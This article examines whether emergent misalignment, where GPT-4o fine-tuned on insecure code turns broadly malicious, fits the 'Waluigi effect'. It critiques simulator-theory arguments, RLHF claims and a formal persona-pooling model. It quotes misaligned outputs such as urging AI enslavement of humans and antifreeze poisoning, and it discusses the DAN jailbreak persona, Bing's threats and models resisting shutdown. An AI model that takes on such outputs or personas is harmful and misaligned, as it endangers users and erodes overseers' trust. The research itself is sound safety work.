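# Is an emergently misaligned model an inverted assistant? The Waluigi explanation and how to test it

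## Emergent misalignment and the Waluigi effect

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of further training a helpful assistant model on a narrow task that involves something harmful, such as writing code with hidden security holes. Afterwards, the model often behaves badly on unrelated questions. It may recommend poison, express admiration for the Nazis or call for the enslavement of humanity. Betley, Tan and colleagues reported and named the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* in February 2025, and *Nature* later published a rewritten version, *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

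The Waluigi effect, proposed in March 2023, is the idea that training a model to have a good property also makes the opposite property easier to bring out. Many readers saw the 2025 result as an example of this effect. They thought a small amount of bad training had turned the assistant into its opposite.

### How a language model becomes an assistant

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word is after a given text. In the first stage of building one, called pretraining, developers adjust the program's internal numbers, its weights, until it predicts an enormous collection of text well, much of it from the internet. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It may follow a question with an answer, a joke or a common misconception, because all of these follow questions on the internet.

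Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations and then, in most cases, on human ratings. In this second step, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score the model's answers, another program learns to predict the scores, and developers train the model further to give answers with high predicted scores. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, as a hospital might do with radiology reports. OpenAI sells fine-tuning as a service, so outside researchers could retrain GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT.

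In this literature, a persona is a character with its own traits and values that a model can write as. Pretraining text contains many kinds of writers and characters, such as scientists, trolls, novelists and swindlers, and a base model can continue text in the manner of any of them. Post-training makes one persona, the assistant, the default. Developers usually describe the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, and they call a model aligned when its behaviour agrees with human values and intentions.

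### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and his co-authors discovered emergent misalignment by accident. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) recounts that researchers at Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, were studying whether models can describe habits they have acquired through fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models on risky choices, such as taking a 50% chance of $100 over a guaranteed $50, and the models then described their own decisions as "risk-seeking". The researchers next fine-tuned a model on insecure code. It rated the security of its code at 15 out of 100, which was reasonable, and its own alignment at 40 out of 100. The researchers then decided to test whether the alignment rating was also accurate.

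The training set held 6,000 examples. In each, a user asks for simple code, such as a function that copies a file, and the assistant replies with only code. The code contains a security vulnerability, and the assistant gives no warning of it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 talk, co-author Evans described the user as "kind of a novice" who might well use the code. The researchers removed all comments from the code and searched it for words that would reveal the flaws, so that no example mentions security or evil. After this fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote vulnerable code more than 80% of the time on programming requests held back from training.

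The researchers then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for, what it thought about humans and AIs, what to do when bored, and what it would do as ruler of the world. Because a language model's answers vary, they asked each question many times and measured the share of misaligned answers. GPT-4o itself scored the answers. The researchers told *Nature*'s referees that their own reading of the answers broadly agreed with its scores, although they had found some failures.

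On these eight questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on average, while the original GPT-4o gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model answered that "Humans should be enslaved by AI." When asked for a wish, it said it wanted to kill humans who were dangerous to it. It suggested that a user who was fed up with her husband bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. A version built on Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, planned a dinner party for Marie Curie, Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein that ended in poisoning.

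The 20% figure is an average over questions the researchers selected. On a larger set of questions, the rate fell to 5.9%, as Quanta Magazine reports. Even on the selected questions, four in five answers were ordinary. The effect was also weaker in GPT-3.5 Turbo, stronger in the later GPT-4.1, and absent in GPT-4o mini unless the researchers asked for code. One of *Nature*'s referees doubted that a minority of answers, generated at a high randomness setting, could support any claim about a misaligned persona. The researchers repeated the test at lower settings and still found the effect. So the effect is real, but the model does not keep the same character from answer to answer, and any explanation of what it has become must account for that.

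Two control experiments narrow down the cause. In the first, Betley and colleagues kept the programming requests but replaced the insecure code with secure code. The resulting model showed no misalignment, so neither fine-tuning by itself nor training on code explains the effect. In the second, they kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. This model showed no misalignment on the main questions either, even though the assistant's side of the training data was identical. The meaning of the act seems to matter, since insecure code helps a student who asks for it but betrays a beginner who is given it without warning.

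The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o to be jailbroken, meaning that it would comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. It became far more compliant with these requests, but its answers to the neutral questions stayed harmless. The insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, including one for a napalm recipe, but gave harmful answers to people who hadn't asked for anything harmful. Emergent misalignment is therefore different from losing the tendency to refuse harmful requests.

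Training on data other than code can also produce the effect. In another experiment, the researchers instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue sequences of numbers. The sequences often included numbers with negative associations, such as 666 and 911. The researchers then removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the sequences alone. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, but only when the questions were formatted like the training data. Sequences generated without the evil instruction did not have this effect. Other groups have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips on extreme sports, in some cases with misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

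Evans offered a tentative explanation in his talk. A malicious assistant would be much more likely than an aligned one to write undisclosed vulnerabilities, so each training step makes the training examples more probable by making the assistant slightly more malicious. In principle, the model could become malicious only when writing code, but nothing in the data rewards it for staying good elsewhere, so the change spreads. This plausibly explains why the misalignment is broad, but not where the malicious character comes from. The Waluigi effect, an older idea, proposes an answer to that question.

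### The Waluigi effect

Cleo Nardo defined the Waluigi effect in March 2023 in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, an essay on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. The proposed effect is that after developers train a language model to satisfy a desirable property, such as honesty, it becomes easier to get the resulting chatbot to satisfy the exact opposite of that property.

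In Nardo's example, someone who wants a chatbot that hates croissants gives GPT-4 the opening of a dialogue. Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and would never eat one, and Bob agrees that they are terrible and adds "Boo France". Alice then tells Bob that he loves bacon and eggs, and he replies that a full English is the only breakfast for a patriot like him. The user's question becomes Alice's next line, and GPT-4 writes Bob's reply.

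According to Nardo, the dialogue fits two characters, though the designer hopes to have specified only one, a man who dislikes croissants. Bob may really dislike them, or he may secretly love them and hide it from a tyrannical government that controls what people eat for breakfast. A reader who met this dialogue on the first page of a novel would suspect that Bob was hiding something. GPT-4 has learned from many novels, and in Nardo's account its replies blend what both Bobs would say. Nardo calls the wanted character a "luigi" and its opposite a "waluigi".

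The names come from Nintendo's Mario games, where Luigi is one of the two heroic brothers and Waluigi is his evil counterpart, an example of what *Paper Review*, a later blog post on emergent misalignment, describes as the "evil twin" trope. The label is a little misleading for Nardo's purposes. A waluigi is the opposite of whatever character the designer asked for, so it is evil only when that character is good, as with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The opposite of a croissant-hater isn't evil, and Nardo describes the croissant-loving Bob more as a criminal or rebellious version of the luigi than as an evil one.

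This case worried people in early 2023. Microsoft had just released a chatbot for its Bing search engine that sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened its testers and tried to persuade a reporter to leave his wife. Nardo took these episodes as evidence for the effect, and supported it with arguments about how stories work and how little it takes to describe an opposite. No controlled experiment supported the claim, and for two years it remained a suggestive idea.

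### How readers joined the two

When the insecure-code paper appeared, some readers immediately connected it to the Waluigi effect. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, collected that week's reactions from X in *On Emergent Misalignment*. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist well known in the field, had asked: "Hard evidence at last for a Waluigi effect?" Emmett Shear, who was briefly chief executive of OpenAI in 2023, thought that the model was not evil in any deep way and was "just inverting all the specific prohibitions it's been given". Under the authors' announcement on LessWrong, one commenter supposed that safety training had specifically discouraged every bad behaviour the model showed, and that it was simpler for the model "to just flip the sign on the whole safety training suite". The commenter therefore predicted that the model would also approve of terror attacks and eagerly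 disparage OpenAI.

This reading is attractive because it accounts for the breadth of the change. If post-training has linked the assistant's good qualities, training against one of them could reverse them all, and 6,000 samples of bad code could have the same effect as a much larger dataset of varied bad behaviour. A referee for *Nature* also raised the idea in peer review, remarking that the models' apparent delight in human suffering might be related to "unpublished work on the Waluigi effect". *Paper Review* went further and treated the experiment as a demonstration that the effect is real.

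Emergent misalignment is an imperfect match for the Waluigi effect. Nardo's croissant example uses a prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Betley and colleagues tried the equivalent with insecure code, placing up to 256 examples in the prompt, and saw no emergent misalignment. This is weak evidence against Nardo, because fine-tuning on as many as 500 examples also failed to produce the effect, so 256 may have been too few. There is a more serious problem. Nardo claims that the opposite behavior becomes "easier" to elicit after a model has learned to be good, and testing this requires comparing the model before and after. An experiment on GPT-4o alone cannot make that comparison, because GPT-4o had already been through post-training. Evans rejected the Waluigi explanation in his talk because of results from base models.

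Mowshowitz had different doubts. He argued that nobody would have needed to train GPT-4o to avoid many of the model's outrageous responses. Its developers, for example, had presumably never forbidden it to use the number 666. He preferred to say that the model had become "antinormative", meaning that it does whatever seems superficially worst and draws on a range of cartoon villains to do so. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked whether training had selected the most salient persona consistent with the data, inverted the previous persona, or done something else. That question is still open. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says that why narrow data generalises so broadly "remains contested".

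Kokotajlo's choice raises the first of two questions, which is whether the fine-tuned model is the assistant reversed or some other bad character. The inversion account holds that the model is still, in a sense, the assistant persona, but with its values reversed. The other-character account holds that fine-tuning has moved the model to a different persona learned from its pretraining text, such as a villain, a troll or a saboteur. Both accounts predict harmful advice, such as putting antifreeze in the muffins, so a test to tell them apart must examine behaviour on which the opposite of an assistant and an ordinary villain would differ.

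The second question is which of the assistant's values should reverse if the assistant is reversed. Martin Randall, another commenter on LessWrong, looked at the answers on gender roles, in which the model called women inferior to men. He pointed out that many people hold some version of that opinion, and that a model trying to do humanity as much damage as possible would have said something else. The answers looked to him like the opposite of "harmless" in particular, in the sense that AI companies give the word. But post-training also teaches useful habits that are neither good nor bad, and Mowshowitz saw no sign that these had reversed. To test this, he suggested teaching a model during post-training that "Shibboleth" is a curse word it must never use, fine-tuning it on insecure code, and seeing whether it starts saying "Shibboleth" a lot. The refusals are also hard to explain as a reversal,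 because refusing a request for napalm is among the things that post-training teaches most deliberately, and the insecure-code model still did it.

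## Why a character's opposite might be easy to reach

Nardo gives three arguments in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* and describes them as one explanation in three wordings. All of them start from a picture of language models called simulator theory. In this picture, a model keeps a weight for every writer or character that might have produced the text so far, and its prediction of the next word is a weighted average of what each of them would write. A prompt changes the weights roughly as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, would change them:

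new weight ∝ old weight × probability that this character would produce the prompt

A character therefore loses weight only when the prompt contains something it would be less likely to say than its rivals would be. The croissant dialogue doesn't shift weight between the two Bobs, because both would say the same lines.

Nardo argues that praising the wanted character more strongly doesn't solve the problem. If a prompt says that Jane has an IQ of 9000 and is perfectly honest, that sentence most likely comes from bad fiction, where supposed geniuses make stupid mistakes to serve the plot. Jane should therefore give worse answers than a character the prompt simply calls smart and honest. Adding that the story is completely true doesn't help either, because a model can treat that sentence as part of the fiction. This is plausible, but as one commenter pointed out, Nardo asserted it without comparing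 the two prompts.

### Rules and their violations

The first argument is that rules usually appear in text near examples of people breaking them. Someone who finds a forum with the rule "do not discuss pink elephants" will expect to find people discussing them. A law against motorbike gangs suggests that the country has motorbike gangs. According to Nardo, a language model learns this pattern from its training text and applies it to rules it has never seen, including the rules a designer writes for a chatbot.

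The observation about text is probably right, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose pink elephants come up in 1% of threads on ordinary forums and 5% of threads on forums that ban them. Mentions are then five times as common where they are banned, but 95% of threads there still comply. A model that had learned these frequencies would usually obey the rule.

It is also unclear whether stricter rules go with more violations. A critique from September 2023, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, gives examples on both sides. Trolls break rules because the rules exist, and more eagerly when they expect to annoy someone. But trolling is rare on financial advice forums and on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, where it is either no fun or not worth the trouble. Israel's Holocaust memorial recognises over 27,000 people who risked their lives to save Jews, while resistance in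 North Korea is rare. Nobody in this debate counted how often each pattern occurs in training text, so an association is possible, but its size is unknown.

Post-training might weaken the association further. Several commenters on Nardo's essay argued that conversations with an AI assistant are a separate genre. In that genre, the assistant refuses a forbidden request and doesn't later turn out to be a rebel. A model trained on enough of these conversations could learn that the conventions of novels don't apply to them.

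### Traits and their signs

The second argument is about how much information it takes to describe a character. Nardo represents a character as a list of traits, each with a signed number, and gives a partial profile for ChatGPT. The right-hand column below adds the same profile with every sign reversed.

| Trait | ChatGPT in Nardo's profile | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Polite | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Politically liberal | +0.4 | −0.4 |
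| Racist | −0.7 | +0.7 |
| Smart | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Deceitful | −0.2 | +0.2 |

Defining complicated concepts like politeness and racism from nothing would take a great deal of information. Specifying the number beside each trait takes very little, and its sign takes only one bit, the answer to a yes-or-no question. Nardo concludes that most of the information needed to specify a character goes into defining its traits. Once training has defined them for the good character, specifying its opposite only requires changing the signs.

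An example with invented numbers shows the size of the saving. Suppose that the model has 4,096 concepts available as traits. Picking one of them takes 12 bits, because 2¹² = 4,096. Let the strength of the trait take 3 bits, enough for eight levels, and its sign 1 bit. Each trait then costs 16 bits, and a character with five traits costs 80. Describing the opposite character from nothing also costs 80 bits. But if the first character is already in place, its traits and strengths can stay, and only the five signs need specifying, at a cost of 5 bits. Nardo writes the general claim as

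K(opposite | original) ≪ K(opposite)

where K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing, and the vertical bar means "given".

Five bits are enough to choose any of the 32 possible patterns of signs, and complete reversal is only one of them. A character that is still polite and smart but has become racist and deceitful also takes 5 bits to specify, as does every other partly reversed assistant. The argument favours complete reversal only if the model has some short way of flipping every sign at once, as English does with the word "opposite". The inversion account depends on this extra assumption, which Nardo doesn't argue for separately.

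The size of the saving also depends on the language used to describe the characters. One commenter objected that a language model already has short names for complicated things. A prompt that sets up a conversation with Picard, the starship captain, takes four tokens (the words or pieces of words that a model reads and writes), and one with an evil Picard takes five. The sign is then a fifth of the description, or a third without the two tokens that only set up the conversation. In another of the commenter's examples, the sign arguably took more tokens than the traits.

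Nardo had partly anticipated this and suggested a different measure, called semiotic complexity:

S(X) = −log₂ P(X)

Here P(X) is the weight the model gives character X before it reads any prompt. Specifying a character with a weight of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10 bits, however long its full description would be. Nardo expected the two measures to agree up to a constant. Nardo conceded that the constant might undermine the explanation, but thought this unlikely.

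This change matters for emergent misalignment because pretraining text is full of villains, so the model doesn't need to build one from nothing. If an ordinary villain has a weight of 1 in 1,000, reaching it takes 10 bits instead of 80, and the reversed assistant, at 5 bits, is only slightly closer. If the villain's weight is 1 in 16, reaching it takes 4 bits, and it is closer than the reversed assistant. We therefore can't use the second argument to choose between the inversion account and the other-character account until someone measures the weights.

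The September critique also argues that, for simple traits such as kindness, asking for a kind character first shouldn't make an unkind one any easier to get, because pretraining has already taught the model what both "kind" and "unkind" mean. A commenter on Nardo's essay made a related point about fine-tuning, which takes far fewer training steps than pretraining and may only steer the model among concepts it already has. If so, pretraining has supplied most of the 80 bits before anyone trains an assistant.

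The other problem is that Nardo's argument covers only how hard the opposite is to specify. *thoughts on the waluigi effect* divides reaching the opposite from a trained assistant into two steps, breaking the trained trait and then specifying its opposite. Suppose post-training reduces the bits needed for specification from 10 to 5 but adds 20 bits of resistance. Reaching the opposite would then take 25 bits, so training would have made it harder to reach, even though it became easier to specify. Nardo defines the effect using the word "easier", so whether it occurs depends on the total number of bits.

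### Heroes and villains

The third argument is that most stories have an antagonist, whose traits readers can often guess by reversing the hero's. Nardo's example is *101 Dalmatians*. Roger and Anita love dogs, show compassion, enjoy simple pleasures and want a family, while Cruella de Vil hates dogs, is cruel, and wants money and fur. She would be an unlikely character in most other stories, but a reader could easily expect someone like her after the first scenes of this one. A language model trained on many books should be able to predict such a character too, so describing the good character also makes the bad one more probable.

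In the example, Cruella enters the story as a villain, but Roger and Anita stay kind. To explain a misaligned assistant, the argument has to be based on plots in which the same character changes sides or turns out to have been lying. The first argument used such a plot for Bob, but these plots are much less common than plots that just include a villain. A chatbot conversation also usually has only two speakers, so there is no obvious place for a third character to enter.

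Heroes and villains don't have to grow together, either. The September critique distinguishes the total weight of the bad characters from how good they are at being bad, and asks whether more heroic heroes come with more villainous villains. Its author scored several stories out of ten for good and evil. *The Lord of the Rings* got 10 for both, *Game of Thrones* got 2 for good and 8 for evil, and many children's stories got 7 for good and 1 for evil. A few personal scores can't settle the matter, but they do show that the training text contains both patterns. (A later formal model derives a link between the two strengths from explicit assumptions about how personas combine.)

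### What carries over to fine-tuning

The three arguments are not equivalent when the change happens in the model's weights, although Nardo treats them as if they were. The arguments about rules and plots concern what is likely to come next in a document that already contains a rule or a hero. When Betley and colleagues asked the insecure-code model for its wish, neither the prompt nor the training examples contained a rule or a hero.

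The argument about traits and signs carries over more directly to fine-tuning. Nardo says explicitly that fine-tuning, RLHF or a prompt can locate the good character. If post-training has stored the assistant in the weights as a set of traits with signs, a later round of fine-tuning could reverse the signs with a small change to the weights. But training adjusts billions of weights a little at a time, and a reversal that takes one English word to describe might require large changes to many of them. The argument applies to fine-tuning only if the network stores characters in a form that is easy to reverse.

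### Does the model have to fall into the bad character?

Nardo also made a much stronger conjecture, that bad characters are attractors, meaning states that a conversation enters and doesn't leave. The reasoning is that a secret croissant-lover might declare that love at any moment, while the honest croissant-hater almost never would, so one declaration rules out the honest Bob for good. No line can rule out the dishonest Bob, because he is imitating the honest one and can say anything the honest one says. Since any line might contain a declaration, Nardo concluded that a long enough conversation will always end with the bad character.

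Microsoft's Bing chatbot seemed to fit. In the examples Nardo cited, it became rude or rebellious and never became polite again.

Commenters soon found a mistake in the reasoning and showed it with a small example. Suppose the good character always writes the letter A, while the bad character writes A or B with equal chance. Each starts with a weight of one half. The good character is twice as likely as the bad one to write A, so each A doubles the odds in its favour. After n As in a row, the bad character's weight is 1/(2ⁿ + 1), and the chance that the next letter is B is half of that.

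| As so far | Weight of the bad character | Chance that the next letter is B | Chance of no B up to and including that letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 5/8 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 9/16 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 1/18 | 17/32 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | 1/2050 | about 0.5002 |

Each step could produce a B, but the chance shrinks so quickly that the total never exceeds one half. The chance of ever seeing a B equals the bad character's starting weight, because choosing each letter from the updated mixture gives the same probabilities as choosing one character at the beginning and keeping it. Nardo accepted this and called the original argument "sloppy".

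Another commenter then proposed a fix. A language model reads only a limited stretch of recent text, called its context window. If the window holds ten letters, the model can take at most ten As into account, so the bad character's weight never falls below 1/1025. Each new letter then has a 1/2050 chance of being a B, so a B will eventually appear, after about 2,050 letters on average. The commenter also assumed that the bad character, once exposed, writes only Bs, since it has no more reason to pretend. The window then always contains a B, and the good character never returns.

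A limited window makes a first lapse certain, but the lapse is permanent only under the extra assumption that bad characters, once exposed, never behave well again. Suppose instead that the bad character keeps choosing between A and B at random after its first B. It will eventually write ten As in a row, which takes 2,046 letters on average. The last B then drops out of the window, and the good character's weight returns to 1024/1025. The model would switch back and forth indefinitely and spend about half its time in each state.

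The average wait also doubles with each letter added to the window, so a window of 50 letters would give a wait of about two million billion letters. Real text is less informative per token than these letters, so the figure can't be applied to a real model. Still, it shows that "eventually" may be too long to matter in any actual conversation. One commenter recalled bad characters appearing sooner than the limited window could explain. Another, who had never seen it happen, suspected that people had picked out the quick cases.

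*Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, Nardo's follow-up of March 2023, turns the repair into a model with friendly and unfriendly tokens. Its bad character pretends to be friendly until its first unfriendly token and is openly unfriendly afterwards, so in the long run only unfriendly text remains. But Nardo also clarified that bad characters are not the only states that trap a language model, or the most likely ones. A language model can get stuck repeating "the dog and the dog and" because each repetition fills its context window with more of the same text. In the comments on the original essay, Nardo wrote that "the waluigi transitions aren't inevitable".

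A commenter under *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* raised an objection that applies even to the weaker version. The last step of a language model gives every token a probability above zero, so the model can leave any state and a bad character can always switch back. Such a switch can also make sense in a story, since some fictional villains repent and others turn out to be undercover heroes. Nardo replied that these undercover heroes probably have little weight, and that they would still deceive and reveal forbidden information.

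The results were mixed in practice. One commenter got a single harmful reply from ChatGPT, which then returned to its usual behaviour, and found that Bing sometimes did the same. Another described a character called VAUNT that often took over the world in ChatGPT's text and then, about half the time, became benevolent. These trials were informal, but they contradict the claim that models never return to good behaviour. Nardo asked whether the ChatGPT character that refused the second request might be a bad character pretending again. The commenter was about 90% confident that it wasn't. But if good behaviour can always be explained as pretence, no conversation could be evidence against the conjecture.

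Pike, in *A 175-Billion-Parameter Goldfish*, gave a simpler explanation for Bing's strange behaviour, attributing it to the context window alone. As a conversation approaches the window's limit, the model starts to lose track of earlier text, and its behaviour changes. This would explain why long conversations went wrong without assuming a hidden character.

### Does RLHF strengthen hidden characters?

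Nardo argued that RLHF doesn't eliminate characters who deceive. It makes badly rated answers rarer, but a secret croissant-lover who knows that the authorities are watching would give anti-croissant answers and get good scores. Nardo concluded that RLHF "selects for the waluigi along with the luigi" and might even make chatbots worse.

One commenter imagines a model that begins with equal weights of one third on Luigi, Waluigi and Bowser, an openly villainous character from the same games. RLHF removes Bowser because he behaves badly in front of the raters. Waluigi hides his bad behavior, so he remains, and he and Luigi now have one half each. Waluigi's weight has risen from a third to a half, but it is still equal to Luigi's, and the total weight of the bad characters has fallen from two thirds to a half.

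Another commenter extended the objection, arguing that many imaginable characters would score well in RLHF, including one who acts like Luigi and then suddenly rants about toaster ovens. Nobody worries about that character, because it never appears in training and so nothing reinforces it separately from ordinary good behaviour. The same is true of a bad character that stays hidden. Anyone who claims that RLHF strengthens it has to explain how training would reinforce a character that never appears.

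Nardo answered with an image of a thousand characters, some of whom are killed for behaving badly while the survivors learn to deceive. The objector replied that training doesn't work this way, which seems right. Training gradually adjusts a single set of weights, and the model doesn't contain characters who watch one another and draw conclusions. A bad character that behaves badly even occasionally will also become somewhat less likely each time, so RLHF should weaken most bad characters and leave unaffected only those that behave perfectly throughout training.

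A different commenter proposed a mechanism that avoids the objection. Suppose a positive value of some quantity x inside the network produces good behaviour and a negative value produces the opposite. In the simplest case, the behaviour is y = wx, where w is one of the model's weights. During RLHF, x is always +1, and training increases w from 1 to 3 because this makes the good behaviour stronger. If an unusual input later makes x equal to −1, y is −3, whereas before RLHF it would have been −1. Training has strengthened the bad behaviour without producing it, because both behaviours depend on the same weight.

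This is the most plausible version of the argument, but in 2023 it was a conjecture with little evidence behind it. Its proposer had trained a small program with one extra input to balance a pole on a cart, and found that it became incompetent when that input moved far from its training value. The proposer had also found neurons in a small version of GPT-2 that normally take slightly negative values but become positive with the right prompt. One respondent pointed out that the opposite of competence is skilled bad behaviour, not incompetence. If good performance is +y, skilled bad behaviour is −y and incompetence is 0. A network that ignores negative inputs would also produce 0, so the cart experiment doesn't show a reversal.

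Nardo's other evidence about RLHF is weak. Nardo cited experiments by Perez and colleagues in which models expressed more worrying preferences, such as not wanting to be shut down, after more RLHF. One commenter replied that agreeableness and conscientiousness had also risen, while psychopathy and narcissism had fallen, which is what one would expect from training for helpfulness and shows no reversal. Nardo also cited signs that RLHF makes models more likely to get stuck in repetitive states, but the same commenter noted that the model in question hadn't gone through RLHF. Bing may not be evidence about RLHF either, since people speculated at the time that Microsoft's chatbot had received little or none.

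The remaining evidence was jailbreak prompts, the best known of which produced a persona called DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", that cheerfully did things OpenAI prohibited. Nardo called it the perfect waluigi to ChatGPT. These personas show that a trained assistant can be made to act against its training, but they don't show that training made this easier, as Nardo claims. Commenters suggested the reverse, that OpenAI had made bad behaviour harder to produce, so people noticed it more when someone succeeded. One of them added that DAN remained friendly and informative, so it was closer to ChatGPT with fewer restrictions than to ChatGPT reversed.

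### The relative cost of the opposite

The part of Nardo's case that survives is that if a model stores characters as traits with signs, and training has put a detailed good character in place, then specifying its opposite takes much less additional information than specifying the same opposite from nothing. This doesn't imply that the model will move to the opposite character, or even that the move has become easier once the difficulty of breaking the trained traits is included.

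The model still needs a push to change character, and in emergent misalignment the push comes from the training examples. According to Evans, they favour any character that would probably write insecure code without mentioning it. A saboteur fits this description as well as a reversed assistant does. Suppose it takes 10 bits to specify the saboteur and 5 to specify the reversed assistant, so that the reversed assistant starts out 32 times as probable. If the saboteur is just 1% more likely than the reversed assistant to write each training example, Bayes' rule would cancel that advantage after about 350 examples, a small part of the insecure-code dataset. Fine-tuning follows Bayes' rule only loosely, so the exact figure means little. But a small difference in how well two characters fit the data can easily outweigh a difference of a few bits, so the reversed assistant's shorter description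 matters mainly when other characters fit the data no better.

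## A formal model in which a stronger good persona brings a stronger bad one

Nardo's arguments leave open whether strengthening a good persona also strengthens a bad one. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) proves that it does under certain assumptions, and presents the result as a formal account of the Waluigi effect. The proof is only a few lines long, so the assumption it depends on is easy to find.

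### How the model combines personas

Lee and colleagues represent a persona as a probability distribution over outcomes, such as the possible next tokens at one point in a text. A persona prefers the outcomes to which it gives high probability. The language model's own distribution P is a weighted product of its personas' distributions, known as a logarithmic pool:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ ÷ Z

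Here o is an outcome, the weights β are zero or more and add up to 1, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Nardo's picture used a weighted average instead. With an average, a reply stays fairly likely if one persona gives it a high probability, but with a product, one persona can almost rule out a reply by giving it a very low probability. The table below shows the difference with invented numbers for a good and a bad persona, each with a weight of one half.

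| Reply | Good persona | Bad persona | Weighted average | Logarithmic pool | Good profile | Bad profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 64% | 4% | 34% | 25% | +1.5 | −2.5 |
| Bland | 32% | 32% | 32% | 50% | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Harmful | 4% | 64% | 34% | 25% | −2.5 | +1.5 |

For the helpful reply, the product is √(0.64 × 0.04) = 0.16. It is 0.32 for the bland reply and 0.16 for the harmful one. Dividing each of the three products by their sum, 0.64, gives the percentages for the pool.

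The last two columns show what the paper calls centred log profiles. The profile of persona i is

vᵢ(o) = log Pᵢ(o) − E[log Pᵢ]

where E is the average over outcomes, weighted by their probability under P. A positive entry means that the persona favours an outcome more than it favours outcomes on average. (The table uses logarithms to base 2.)

To compare two personas, Lee and colleagues multiply their profiles outcome by outcome and average the products, again using the probabilities under P, to get the inner product ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩. A persona is anti-aligned with the good persona if their inner product is negative, as it is in the table (−1.75). The norm ‖v‖ of a profile is the square root of its inner product with itself and measures how strong the persona's preferences are. Both profiles in the table have a norm of 1.5.

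Being anti-aligned with a persona is a much weaker condition than being its opposite. The two personas in the table agree about bland replies, and a troll, a villain and a saboteur could all be anti-aligned with the same helpful assistant.

The profiles also show what happens when the weights change. According to the paper's Theorem 18, small weight changes Δβ turn P into a new distribution P′ with

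log(P′(o) / P(o)) ≈ Δβ₁v₁(o) + … + Δβₙvₙ(o)

The left-hand side is the change in the model's behaviour, and its norm is the size of that change. The approximation omits a remainder that becomes negligible as the weight changes shrink.

### Why the bad persona gains weight

Suppose the good persona gains weight but the model's behaviour stays almost the same. Something must then be cancelling the good persona's influence. Theorem 19 makes this exact. Let H be the good persona, δ its gain in weight, and ε the largest change in behaviour allowed. Ignoring the remainder,

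G ≥ δ‖v_H‖² − ε‖v_H‖ − L

G is the total offset from anti-aligned personas that gain weight, where each contributes its gain times the size of its inner product with v_H. L is the total offset from all other personas that lose weight, where each contributes its loss times its inner product with v_H.

The proof takes the inner product of the total change in behaviour with v_H. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most ε‖v_H‖. The good persona's gain contributes δ‖v_H‖². If that exceeds ε‖v_H‖, negative contributions must offset the excess, and they can come only from personas anti-aligned with v_H that gain weight or personas aligned with v_H that lose it.

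For example, let the good persona's profile have a norm of 1, its weight rise by 0.2, and behaviour move by at most 0.05. Other personas must then offset 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. If the bad persona's inner product with the good one is −0.5, each unit of weight it gains offsets 0.5, so its weight must rise by at least 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.3.

The good and bad personas have gained a total of 0.5, and weight changes must sum to zero, so other personas must lose 0.5. If one of these were similar to the good persona, its loss would offset part of the good persona's gain, and the bad persona could gain less. The figure of 0.3 therefore assumes that the 0.5 comes from a persona unrelated to the good one, with an inner product of zero. At exactly 0.3, the limit on behaviour leaves no room for any other change, so the unrelated persona must also share the bad persona's preferences other than its opposition to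 the good one.

Lee and colleagues also give a simpler version for a single bad persona. It assumes that no other persona loses weight, a condition stated in both the main text and the appendix. This condition can't hold whenever the theorem requires an offset. The good persona gains weight and only the bad persona may lose any, so in the example the bad persona must lose at least 0.2 and can't also gain 0.3. The general inequality is unaffected, and the simpler version works if unrelated personas may lose weight, as they do in the example.

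However, the general inequality can hold without a bad persona gaining weight. Suppose the model also has a mildly helpful persona, with the same preferences as the good one but three quarters as strong. Moving 0.2 of the weight from the mild persona to the strong one changes behaviour by 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, which is within the limit, and leaves the bad persona's weight unchanged. This describes training for helpfulness at least as naturally as the version in which a bad persona grows.

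### Does assistant training keep behaviour almost fixed?

The result depends on the assumption that behaviour barely changes while the good persona gains weight. The same reasoning works for a weighted average as well as a product. Without the assumption, training could move 0.2 of the weight from the bad persona to the good one, which is what developers hope it will do. In the example, this would change behaviour by at least 0.3, six times the limit on behaviour change. Once that limit reaches 0.2, the theorem no longer requires any offset.

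Lee and colleagues give two reasons for the assumption. The first concerns groups of personas that all benefit from being combined into a pool. They score a persona by the average log-probability it gives to outcomes, and it benefits if it scores higher on the pool's outcomes than on its own. They prove that if a distribution can be formed by pooling such a group, so can every sufficiently similar distribution, and they take this to mean that small changes in training preserve the group. But their proof adjusts the personas and keeps the weights fixed, and Theorem 19 does the reverse, so preserving the group gives no reason for the bad persona's weight to rise. The two personas in the table also don't form such a group, because each scores about one bit lower on the pool's outcomes than on its own.

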